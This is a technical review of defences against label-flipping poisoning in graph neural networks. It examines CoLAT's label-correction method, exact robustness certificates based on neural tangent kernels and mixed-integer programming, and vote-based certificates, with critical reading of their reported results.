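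False labels lower a graph's homophily only slightly, so a defender can't easily detect an attack by measuring it. On Cora-ML, flipping 30% of the labels with the same attack lowered the share of edges within a class from 0.82 to 0.77, and on PubMed from 0.84 to 0.83. Labelled nodes are a small part of these graphs, so even many false labels affect few edges. The defender also doesn't know what the share was before the attack. A useful check for disagreement therefore has to look at individual nodes.

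### Changing suspicious labels during training

CoLAT, the method of Bissessur and colleagues, makes such a check in every round of training and changes the labels that fail it. They begin with a contest between a defender, who sets the model's weights $\theta$, and an attacker, who may flip up to $k$ labels:

$$\min_\theta \;\; \max_{\text{up to } k \text{ flips}} \;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(p_i, y'_i)$$

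Here $n$ is the number of labelled nodes, $y'_i$ is the label of node $i$ after the flips, $p_i$ is the vector of class probabilities that the model with weights $\theta$ predicts for that node, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss. The attacker picks the flips that raise the loss most, and the defender looks for weights that keep the loss low under those flips.

The attacker's half of the problem is easy to solve for fixed weights, although Bissessur and colleagues call it intractable because there are so many combinations of flips. Each label adds its own term to the total loss, so the attacker can find the worst class for each node separately and flip the $k$ labels whose loss would rise most. These would usually be labels that the model already fits with confidence. CoLAT instead chooses labels that disagree with their neighbours, so the attacker-defender formulation only loosely describes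 what the method does.

A second GCN, the detector, measures the disagreement. It gives each node a vector $z_i$ of length 1, so that $z_i \cdot z_j$ is 1 for two identical vectors and lower for less similar ones. Each edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ has a cost:

$$\ell_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 - z_i \cdot z_j & \text{if the labels match} \\ \max(0,\; z_i \cdot z_j - \gamma) & \text{if they differ} \end{cases}$$

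Training the detector lowers the average loss over all edges. This pulls neighbours with the same label together and pushes neighbours with different labels apart until their similarity falls to the margin $\gamma$, which Bissessur and colleagues set to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. A falsely labelled paper is hard to push away from its neighbours because it shares their words and citations. If its similarity to a neighbour stays at 0.9 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the loss on their edge is 0.4 when the labels differ and would be 0.1 if they matched.

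The inconsistency score of a labelled node is the average cost of its edges:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{d_i}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \ell_{ij}$$

where $d_i$ is its degree and $N(i)$ is its set of neighbours. Each round of training then has four steps:

1. Update the classifier on the current labels.
2. Update the detector on the same labels and compute the scores.
3. Select the $k$ labelled nodes with the highest scores.
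4. Give each of them the class with the highest loss under the classifier, excluding its current label.

The next round uses the changed labels. Bissessur and colleagues tried values of $k$ equal to 3%, 5% and 10% of the labels.

The last step seems counterintuitive, because the class with the highest loss is the one to which the classifier gives the lowest probability. If a paper on genetics has the false label "theory", CoLAT will probably not change it straight to "genetics", but it may do so eventually. A new label that still clashes with the neighbours keeps the paper's score high, so a later round changes it again. Once the label agrees with the neighbours, the score drops and the label tends to stay.

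### Accuracy under attack

The table shows accuracy on Cora-ML under the two-class kernel attack and the any-class linear attack. All the methods use a GCN.

| Method | No flips | Two classes, 10% | Two classes, 30% | Any class, 10% | Any class, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 82.7 | 64.7 | 46.3 | 66.7 | 35.6 |
| PI-GNN | 82.4 | 67.3 | 45.8 | 74.5 | 48.9 |
| RTGNN | 63.0 | 58.9 | 38.2 | 57.4 | 43.6 |
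| CRGNN | 80.9 | 63.1 | 46.4 | 62.1 | 34.2 |
| CP | 81.2 | 65.6 | 46.6 | 69.7 | 37.6 |
| CoLAT | 83.8 | 77.7 | 53.4 | 78.8 | 67.4 |

CoLAT has the highest accuracy in every column, beating the next best method by as much as 18 points. PI-GNN, which trains on whether pairs of nodes share a class, is the only other method that clearly improves on the GCN at both rates of the any-class attack without losing accuracy on clean labels. It comes close to CoLAT under LafAK, scoring 77.8% against 79.0% at a flipping rate of 10% and 61.0% against 62.2% at 30%. On Citeseer, it beats CoLAT by nearly 8 points when the any-class attack flips 20% of labels.

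RTGNN's results on Cora-ML probably understate how well the method works. With no false labels, it scored 63.0%, almost 20 points below the undefended GCN. It did better than that on Cora-ML in Kim and colleagues' benchmark, even with nearly a third of the labels wrong. Something seems to have gone wrong, even though Bissessur and colleagues ran RTGNN with the public code of Wang and colleagues and tried 50 combinations of settings. On a graph of 34,493 physicists linked by joint papers, RTGNN matched the GCN on clean labels. Under the two-class attack at 10%, it kept 92.5% accuracy while the GCN fell to 65.8%, but at 20% RTGNN fell to 45.9%.

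The results for that physics graph appear to contain a copying error. CRGNN's four scores under the any-class attack, and their standard deviations, are identical to its scores on Citeseer. This doesn't affect CoLAT's results, but it weakens the comparison on that graph.

CoLAT is much less effective against the two-class attack when many labels are false. Suppose the two classes have 120 of Cora-ML's 280 training and validation labels. Flipping 10% of the 280 labels makes 28 of those 120 false, or 23%, so most of the labels around a false one are still correct. Flipping 30% makes 84 false, or 70%. Most labels in the two classes are then false, and a label that disagrees with its neighbours is more likely to be correct. At a rate of 50%, CoLAT scored 22.6% under the two-class attack but 61.1% under the any-class attack.

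CoLAT's benefit also depends on the architecture. Under LafAK at 30% on Cora-ML, it raised accuracy from 52.0% to 62.2% with GCNs, from 58.0% to 75.2% with GraphSAGE and from 53.0% to 76.1% with graph attention networks.

### More false labels than before

The one count that Bissessur and colleagues give for Cora-ML doesn't support the idea that CoLAT succeeds by repairing labels. The any-class attack had falsified 28 labels, 10% of the total.

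| What CoLAT did | Labels |
|---|---|
| Restored a false label to the true class | 10 |
| Moved a false label to another wrong class | 7 |
| Left a false label alone | 11 |
| Changed a correct label to a wrong class | 13 |

In one run, CoLAT removed 10 label errors and added 13, so training ended with 31 false labels instead of 28, but accuracy was about 12 points higher than without the defence. In another run, under the two-class attack, CoLAT restored no labels and accuracy was still about 10 points higher.

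CoLAT probably helped by breaking up the attack. The attacker had chosen 28 flips to do damage together, and only 11 of them remained. The 20 wrong labels it added weren't optimised to mislead the model, and scattered errors partly cancel out, as they do under uniform noise. The labels also kept changing during training, which gave the classifier less time to memorise any particular false one. Bissessur and colleagues attribute the gain to both the repairs and the changing labels.

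Their ablations, in which they removed or replaced parts of the method, fit this account. At a flipping rate of 20%, using the detector to change suspicious labels only once, before training, improved on an undefended GCN by about 1 point under the two-class attack and 8 under the any-class attack. The full method gained about 13 and 26 points, so repeating the changes matters a great deal against these attacks. Under LafAK at the same rate, the single correction achieved a larger share of the full method's gain, raising accuracy from 61.5% to 66.4%, compared with 70.1% for the full method.

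Which labels the defence changes also matters. When Bissessur and colleagues selected nodes by the classifier's loss instead of the detector's score, the gain under the any-class attack at 30% shrank from 31 points to about 5. They report a similar contrast for the two-class attack at 30%, with gains of 13 and 0.4 points, but their main results give the full method a gain of 7 points at 30% and 13 at 20%. Changing the labels that agreed best with their neighbours was worse still, and reduced accuracy on clean data to 68.7%.

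### How they chose the final model

Bissessur and colleagues follow the corrected protocol of Lingam and colleagues, in which the attacker falsifies validation labels as well as training labels. They chose each method's settings by its validation accuracy and report averages over five runs. Because CoLAT was tuned without a set of correct labels, its results are more credible than those in the older tests of CP.

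Early stopping may have favoured CoLAT, since the paper mentions it only for that method, while the other methods trained for 200 rounds. Stopping early can help by itself, but it can't explain most of the gain, because the version that corrected labels only once also stopped early and gained much less.

CoLAT runs quickly. On the physics graph it took 7.7 seconds, compared with 4.2 for a plain GCN, 174 for CP and 859 for RTGNN. PI-GNN ran out of memory.

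### Large graphs and graphs with low homophily

On ogbn-arxiv, CoLAT made almost no difference until the attack was severe. With 10% of labels flipped, accuracy was 68.1% with CoLAT and 68.4% without a defence under the two-class attack, and 65.7% and 64.4% under the any-class attack. With 30% flipped, CoLAT raised accuracy from 47.4% to 61.8% under the two-class attack, but only from 20.7% to 24.9% under the any-class attack. To save time on a graph this large, Bissessur and colleagues also tried updating the detector only once every 5, 10 or 20 classifier updates, and much of the gain remained.

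The detector relies on neighbours sharing a class, so it gets little useful information where they usually don't. In Actor, a graph of 7,600 actors, only 22% of edges join two nodes of the same class. CoLAT scored 26.9% there under the two-class attack at 10%, slightly below the undefended GCN's 27.3%. Under the any-class attack, it scored 24.4% against the GCN's 20.0%. A simple detector that ignored the edges reached 25.1%, so CoLAT's gain probably didn't come from the neighbours' labels.

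On Amazon-ratings, a product graph that also has low homophily, the defence reduced accuracy on clean labels from 44.1% to 38.9%. Bissessur and colleagues write that CoLAT does better than the plain GCN there at high flipping rates. This is true of the two-class attack from 30% upwards, but under the any-class attack CoLAT was more accurate than the GCN at 20% and less accurate at 30%, 40% and 50%.

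### What CoLAT might do with a mislabelled hub

Bissessur and colleagues tested CoLAT against the kernel attack, the linear attack and LafAK. They did not test it against degree-targeted or random flips, so CoLAT's performance on mislabelled hubs can only be inferred from the score.

Dividing by degree makes the scores of hubs and other nodes comparable, but it also discards the main advantage of checking a hub, which is that many neighbours provide stronger evidence than one. Take the edge costs from earlier, 0.1 for matching labels and 0.4 for different ones, and assume that every neighbour has a label. A hub has 20 neighbours, 16 of them from its own class. With its true label, its score is 0.16. If the attacker gives it a wrong class that only one neighbour shares, the score rises to

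$$\frac{19 \times 0.4 + 1 \times 0.1}{20} = 0.385$$

This large increase would stand out among other hubs. But a correctly labelled paper whose single neighbour belongs to another class scores 0.4. If 20% of neighbours belong to other classes, one in five papers with a single neighbour would rank above the mislabelled hub. CoLAT changes only the $k$ highest-scoring labels in each round, so it could change the labels of these papers instead of the hub's.

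The hub's neighbours could be harmed in the same way. A correctly labelled paper whose only edge leads to the mislabelled hub also scores 0.4, so CoLAT may change the paper's label before it changes the hub's. The paper's score then stays high until its label matches the hub's false one, so the mechanism that usually repairs labels would copy the error.

Unlabelled neighbours are a further problem. The edge cost requires a label at both ends, but most nodes in these graphs have none, and Bissessur and colleagues don't explain how they handle the other edges. If those edges have a cost of zero but still count towards the degree, a mislabelled hub with 40 neighbours, four of which have labels that disagree with it, scores only 0.04, while a paper with two neighbours, one of which has a label that disagrees, scores 0.2. Dividing by the number of labelled neighbours would remove this particular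 problem.

CoLAT might still withstand degree-targeted flips. The standard attack gives hubs random wrong classes, which do limited harm even to an undefended GCN, and CoLAT can help without finding the false labels. A test would need random flips as a control and should record how often CoLAT changes the labels of mislabelled hubs and their neighbours.

An attacker who knows about the detector is a greater concern. Bissessur and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker might exploit the detector's assumptions, but they didn't test this. They argue that the best attack would take a lot of computation because the labels change throughout training. A cruder attack could avoid that computation by flipping a hub and its labelled neighbours to the same wrong class, so that their labels still agree with each other. If Cora-ML's 280 labels are spread at random, a hub with 40 neighbours has about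 four labelled ones, so the attacker would need about five flips.

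## Proofs that a prediction survives any set of flips

A certificate is a proof that no set of label flips within a given budget can change a prediction, including flips aimed at the highest-degree nodes. Experiments can show that some set of flips does harm, but a failed attack doesn't prove that a prediction is safe, because a better attack may exist.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch et al., 2024) gives the first certificate against label flipping for graph neural networks. The certificate is exact, so whenever the proof fails, some set of flips changes the prediction. The nodes in that set may have few edges, so a failed proof isn't evidence that flipping the labels of high-degree nodes would change the prediction.

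### From training to a list of inequalities

Since nobody can retrain the model for every set of flips, Sabanayagam and colleagues describe the outcome of training with equations, which they can do for extremely wide networks. As the layers widen without limit, the result of training comes to depend on the features and edges only through a fixed table, the neural tangent kernel:

$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\langle \nabla_\theta f_i, \nabla_\theta f_j\rangle\big]$$

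Here $f_i$ is the network's output for node $i$, and the average is over random starting weights $\theta$. The entry $Q_{ij}$ measures how similarly the outputs for nodes $i$ and $j$ respond to small changes in the weights. The table doesn't depend on the labels, so flipping them can't change it.

Take two classes, written +1 and −1, and $m$ labelled nodes. If training uses a loss of $\max(0, 1 - y_i f_i)$ at each labelled node, plus a penalty on large weights in the last layer, the infinitely wide network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. The machine gives each label a weight $\alpha_i$ and scores node $t$ by

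$$f_t = \sum_{i=1}^m y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}$$

The sign of the score is the predicted class. Training is complete when every weight satisfies

$$\alpha_i = 0 \text{ if } y_i f_i > 1, \qquad \alpha_i = C \text{ if } y_i f_i < 1, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le C \text{ if } y_i f_i = 1$$

where the constant $C$ sets how hard the model tries to fit its labels. A label that the model already fits comfortably has no weight, and one that it fits badly has the maximum.

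The attacker looks for altered labels $\tilde{y}$, within the budget, that push the score of node $t$ as far as possible towards the other class. The weights must satisfy the conditions above for the altered labels, so the attacker's problem includes all of training. If even the worst score keeps its original sign, no set of flips within the budget can change the prediction.

The remaining difficulty is that the problem multiplies unknowns together, as in $\tilde{y}_i\alpha_i$. But $\tilde{y}_i$ is either +1 or −1, so this product is either $\alpha_i$ or $-\alpha_i$, which a few linear inequalities can express exactly. The same method works for the conditions on the weights. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. It has three such variables per label, one for the flip and two for the conditions on the weight.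 A standard solver finds the true worst case by searching through the choices and discarding whole groups that can't contain it.

### One prediction or the whole test set

Certifying each node separately assumes that the attacker can choose different flips for each one. A real attacker has to choose one set of flips, and the model trained on the resulting labels makes all the predictions. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore wrote a second program, which finds the largest number of test predictions that one set of flips can change.

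Suppose there are three test nodes, the attacker can flip one label, and a different flip changes each prediction. No particular prediction is guaranteed to survive, but at least two of the three always will. A person worried about one particular prediction needs a certificate for that prediction, while a developer worried about overall accuracy needs a certificate for how many predictions survive the same attack.

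### How many predictions survive

Most of the tests use two-class graphs, including Polblogs and the two largest classes of Cora-ML and Citeseer. The Cora-ML subset has 1,245 papers, only 20 of which have labels, so a 5% budget allows one flip.

With single-node certificates on this graph, 79.1% of APPNP's predictions were both correct and safe from any one flip, compared with 52.8% for GraphSAGE and 22.7% for a network that ignores the edges. No model had any predictions that were safe from four flips. On the full six-class Citeseer, with 120 labels, a GCN classified 66% of the test papers correctly, but only 10.7% of its predictions were both correct and safe from one flip, and none were safe from two.

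The guarantees for the whole test set are much stronger. The next table gives the share of two-class Cora-ML predictions that stay the same under the worst flips, averaged over five runs with 50 test papers each. SGC is the linearised GCN.

| Flips among 20 labels | GCN | SGC | APPNP | GraphSAGE | No edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 89.6 | 80.4 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 55.6 | 63.2 | 62.4 | 56.8 | 44.0 |
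| 3 | 46.8 | 49.6 | 45.6 | 48.4 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 43.6 | 46.0 | 42.8 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 5 | 43.6 | 45.2 | 42.0 | 42.4 | 37.6 |
| 6 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 38.8 | 37.6 | 34.4 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 0.4 | 12.0 | 17.2 |

One flip can change about 14% of a GCN's predictions. This is similar to the 17-point drop in accuracy that Lingam and colleagues found by exhaustive search on their toy graph. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the certificate counts every changed prediction, including those that were wrong before the flip.

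No architecture was the most robust on every graph. Averaged over all budgets, SGC ranked first of eight models on Cora-ML but seventh on Citeseer, where GraphSAGE came first. SGC ranked at least slightly above the GCN on both graphs, and on Polblogs the difference was large. With 10% of labels flipped, 89.6% of SGC's predictions survived, compared with 42.4% of the GCN's. Adding layers generally made models less robust.

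### Why the guarantees level off

The figures in the table hardly change between three and six flips, then drop sharply. Sabanayagam and colleagues found such plateaus for many models and graphs and leave their cause as an open question.

One possible explanation is that the worst attack pushes the model toward one class until it puts every paper in that class. If 56% of the predictions are for one class and 44% for the other, moving every paper into the smaller class changes 56% of them. To change the rest too, the attacker has to make the model swap the two classes, which takes many more flips. This would also explain why no single prediction is safe from four flips while over 40% survive any one attack, since the attacker can push the model toward either class but not both at once.

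The results on Polblogs fit this account. With 5% of labels flipped, the share of predictions that survived ranged from 72% to 96% across six graph models. With 25% flipped, the share was between 38% and 43% for all six, as expected if it depends on the sizes of the classes and not on the model. Checking the predictions under the worst flips would show whether this account is correct.

### Edges and degree

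Sabanayagam and colleagues varied the number of edges in synthetic graphs of 200 nodes, but they don't break their results down by degree. At small and intermediate budgets, more predictions stayed safe in denser graphs and in graphs with higher homophily. This held even in graphs where each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many edges, which produces hubs. With very large budgets, the benefit can reverse. In the last row of the table, the model that ignores the edges does best.

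These results concern the density of the whole graph, where higher density gives every node more neighbours with correct labels. An attacker who flips a hub's label relies on the edges of one node, and that could still work in a dense graph.

They also compared GCN normalisation with plain averaging, and which one was more robust depended on the graph. The comparison doesn't test the earlier prediction that a hub's label counts for more in a GCN, because the worst flips may be on other nodes. A direct test would be easy to add, since the solver returns the worst set of flips along with the proof. It would only need to compare the degrees of the flipped nodes with those of the other labelled nodes.

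### Few labels and very wide networks

The time to solve the program can grow exponentially with the number of labels. Certifying one prediction on two-class Cora-ML took seconds to minutes, but certifying the test set took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days. On the full Cora-ML, the exact method was too slow, and a looser version took about 20 minutes per node. The usual training set for the full Cora-ML has seven times as many labels as the two-class tests used.

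The guarantee also assumes that $C$ is fixed in advance. A defender who picks settings by their accuracy on the poisoned labels, as in the corrected protocol of Lingam and colleagues, lets the attacker influence that choice too.

Real networks aren't infinitely wide. For a network whose narrowest layer has $w$ units, the difference from the support vector machine shrinks roughly in proportion to $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$, with a probability that approaches 1. The theory doesn't give the constants in this bound, so a developer can't use it to determine whether a GCN with, say, 64 units is wide enough for the proof to apply.

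In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) avoid this assumption by writing every step of ordinary training into the program. This severely limits what the method can handle. They tested only models with a single linear layer, none of them on graphs, and with 100 training points the solver could prove which flips were worst only when the attacker could flip at most five labels. Each proof also holds for just one random seed.

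### Certifying by sorting

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, found a case in which the program becomes unnecessary. If $C$ is small enough that

$$C \max_i \sum_j |Q_{ij}| \le 1$$

then every weight $\alpha_i$ equals $C$, whatever the labels are. The prediction is then a simple weighted vote, the sign of $\sum_i y_i Q_{ti}$, and flipping a label just reverses its contribution. To find the smallest harmful set, the attacker sorts the labels by how much they support the current prediction and flips them from the top until the sign changes.

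This makes it easy to compare the worst flips with flips that target high-degree nodes. In the made-up example below, five labels contribute a total score of 9 in favour of the correct class.

| Labelled node | Degree | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 3 |
| C | 40 | 2 |
| D | 12 | 1 |
| E | 5 | −1 |

Flipping A lowers the score to 1, and flipping B as well lowers it to −5. The prediction is therefore safe from any one flip but not from two. An attacker who chooses nodes by degree flips C and D first, which leaves the score at 3, so the attacker needs a third flip to succeed.

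Mohgaonkar and colleagues also handle kernel regression, in which each label again has a fixed weight. If the kernel is the overlap between the diffused features of two nodes, these weights are the influences $M_{ij}$ from the ridge formula. Sorting should therefore give exact certificates for a linearised GCN trained by ridge regression, with no assumption about width. They tested their method on images, and on CIFAR-10 they could certify some predictions against 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels. The small value of $C$ limits how closely the model can fit its labels, which may reduce its accuracy.

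### One vote per group of labels

A different approach works for networks of ordinary width. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, divide the labels into groups, train a separate graph neural network on each group, and predict the class with the most votes. Each label's group depends on its node's features, so flipping labels can't change the grouping, and one flip changes at most one vote. If 60 of 80 networks vote for the right class and 15 for the runner-up, each changed vote narrows the lead of 45 by at most two, so the prediction survives any 22 flips.

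The proof assumes that each flip gives the attacker full control of the network trained on that label. Flipping a hub's label may badly damage that network's accuracy, but it still changes only one vote, the same as flipping the label of a paper with a single citation. The guarantee therefore holds even when the attacker targets high-degree nodes.

The weakness is that each network is trained on very few labels. On Cora-ML, splitting 843 labels into 80 groups left each network with about ten labels for seven classes, and the vote was right only about 40% of the time. Gosch and colleagues addressed this by generating extra labels within each group, first by label propagation and then from a trained network's most confident predictions. Accuracy rose to around 80%, about the same as for a GCN trained on all the labels. Training took about 6 seconds per group, and the method also ran on ogbn-arxiv.

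On two-class Cora-ML with 5% of labels flipped, 66.5% of predictions were provably correct under the vote and 68.7% under the exact certificate. With 10% flipped, the figures were 36.2% and 32.6%. The two methods certify different models, so these small differences don't show which proof is tighter.

The vote can certify at most half as many flips as there are groups. With 80 groups, that is 40 flips, or just under 5% of the 843 labels, which already cover 30% of the graph. The method also can't certify a single, already-trained GCN. In tests on synthetic graphs, it helped only when at least 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, because label propagation otherwise fills the groups with wrong labels.
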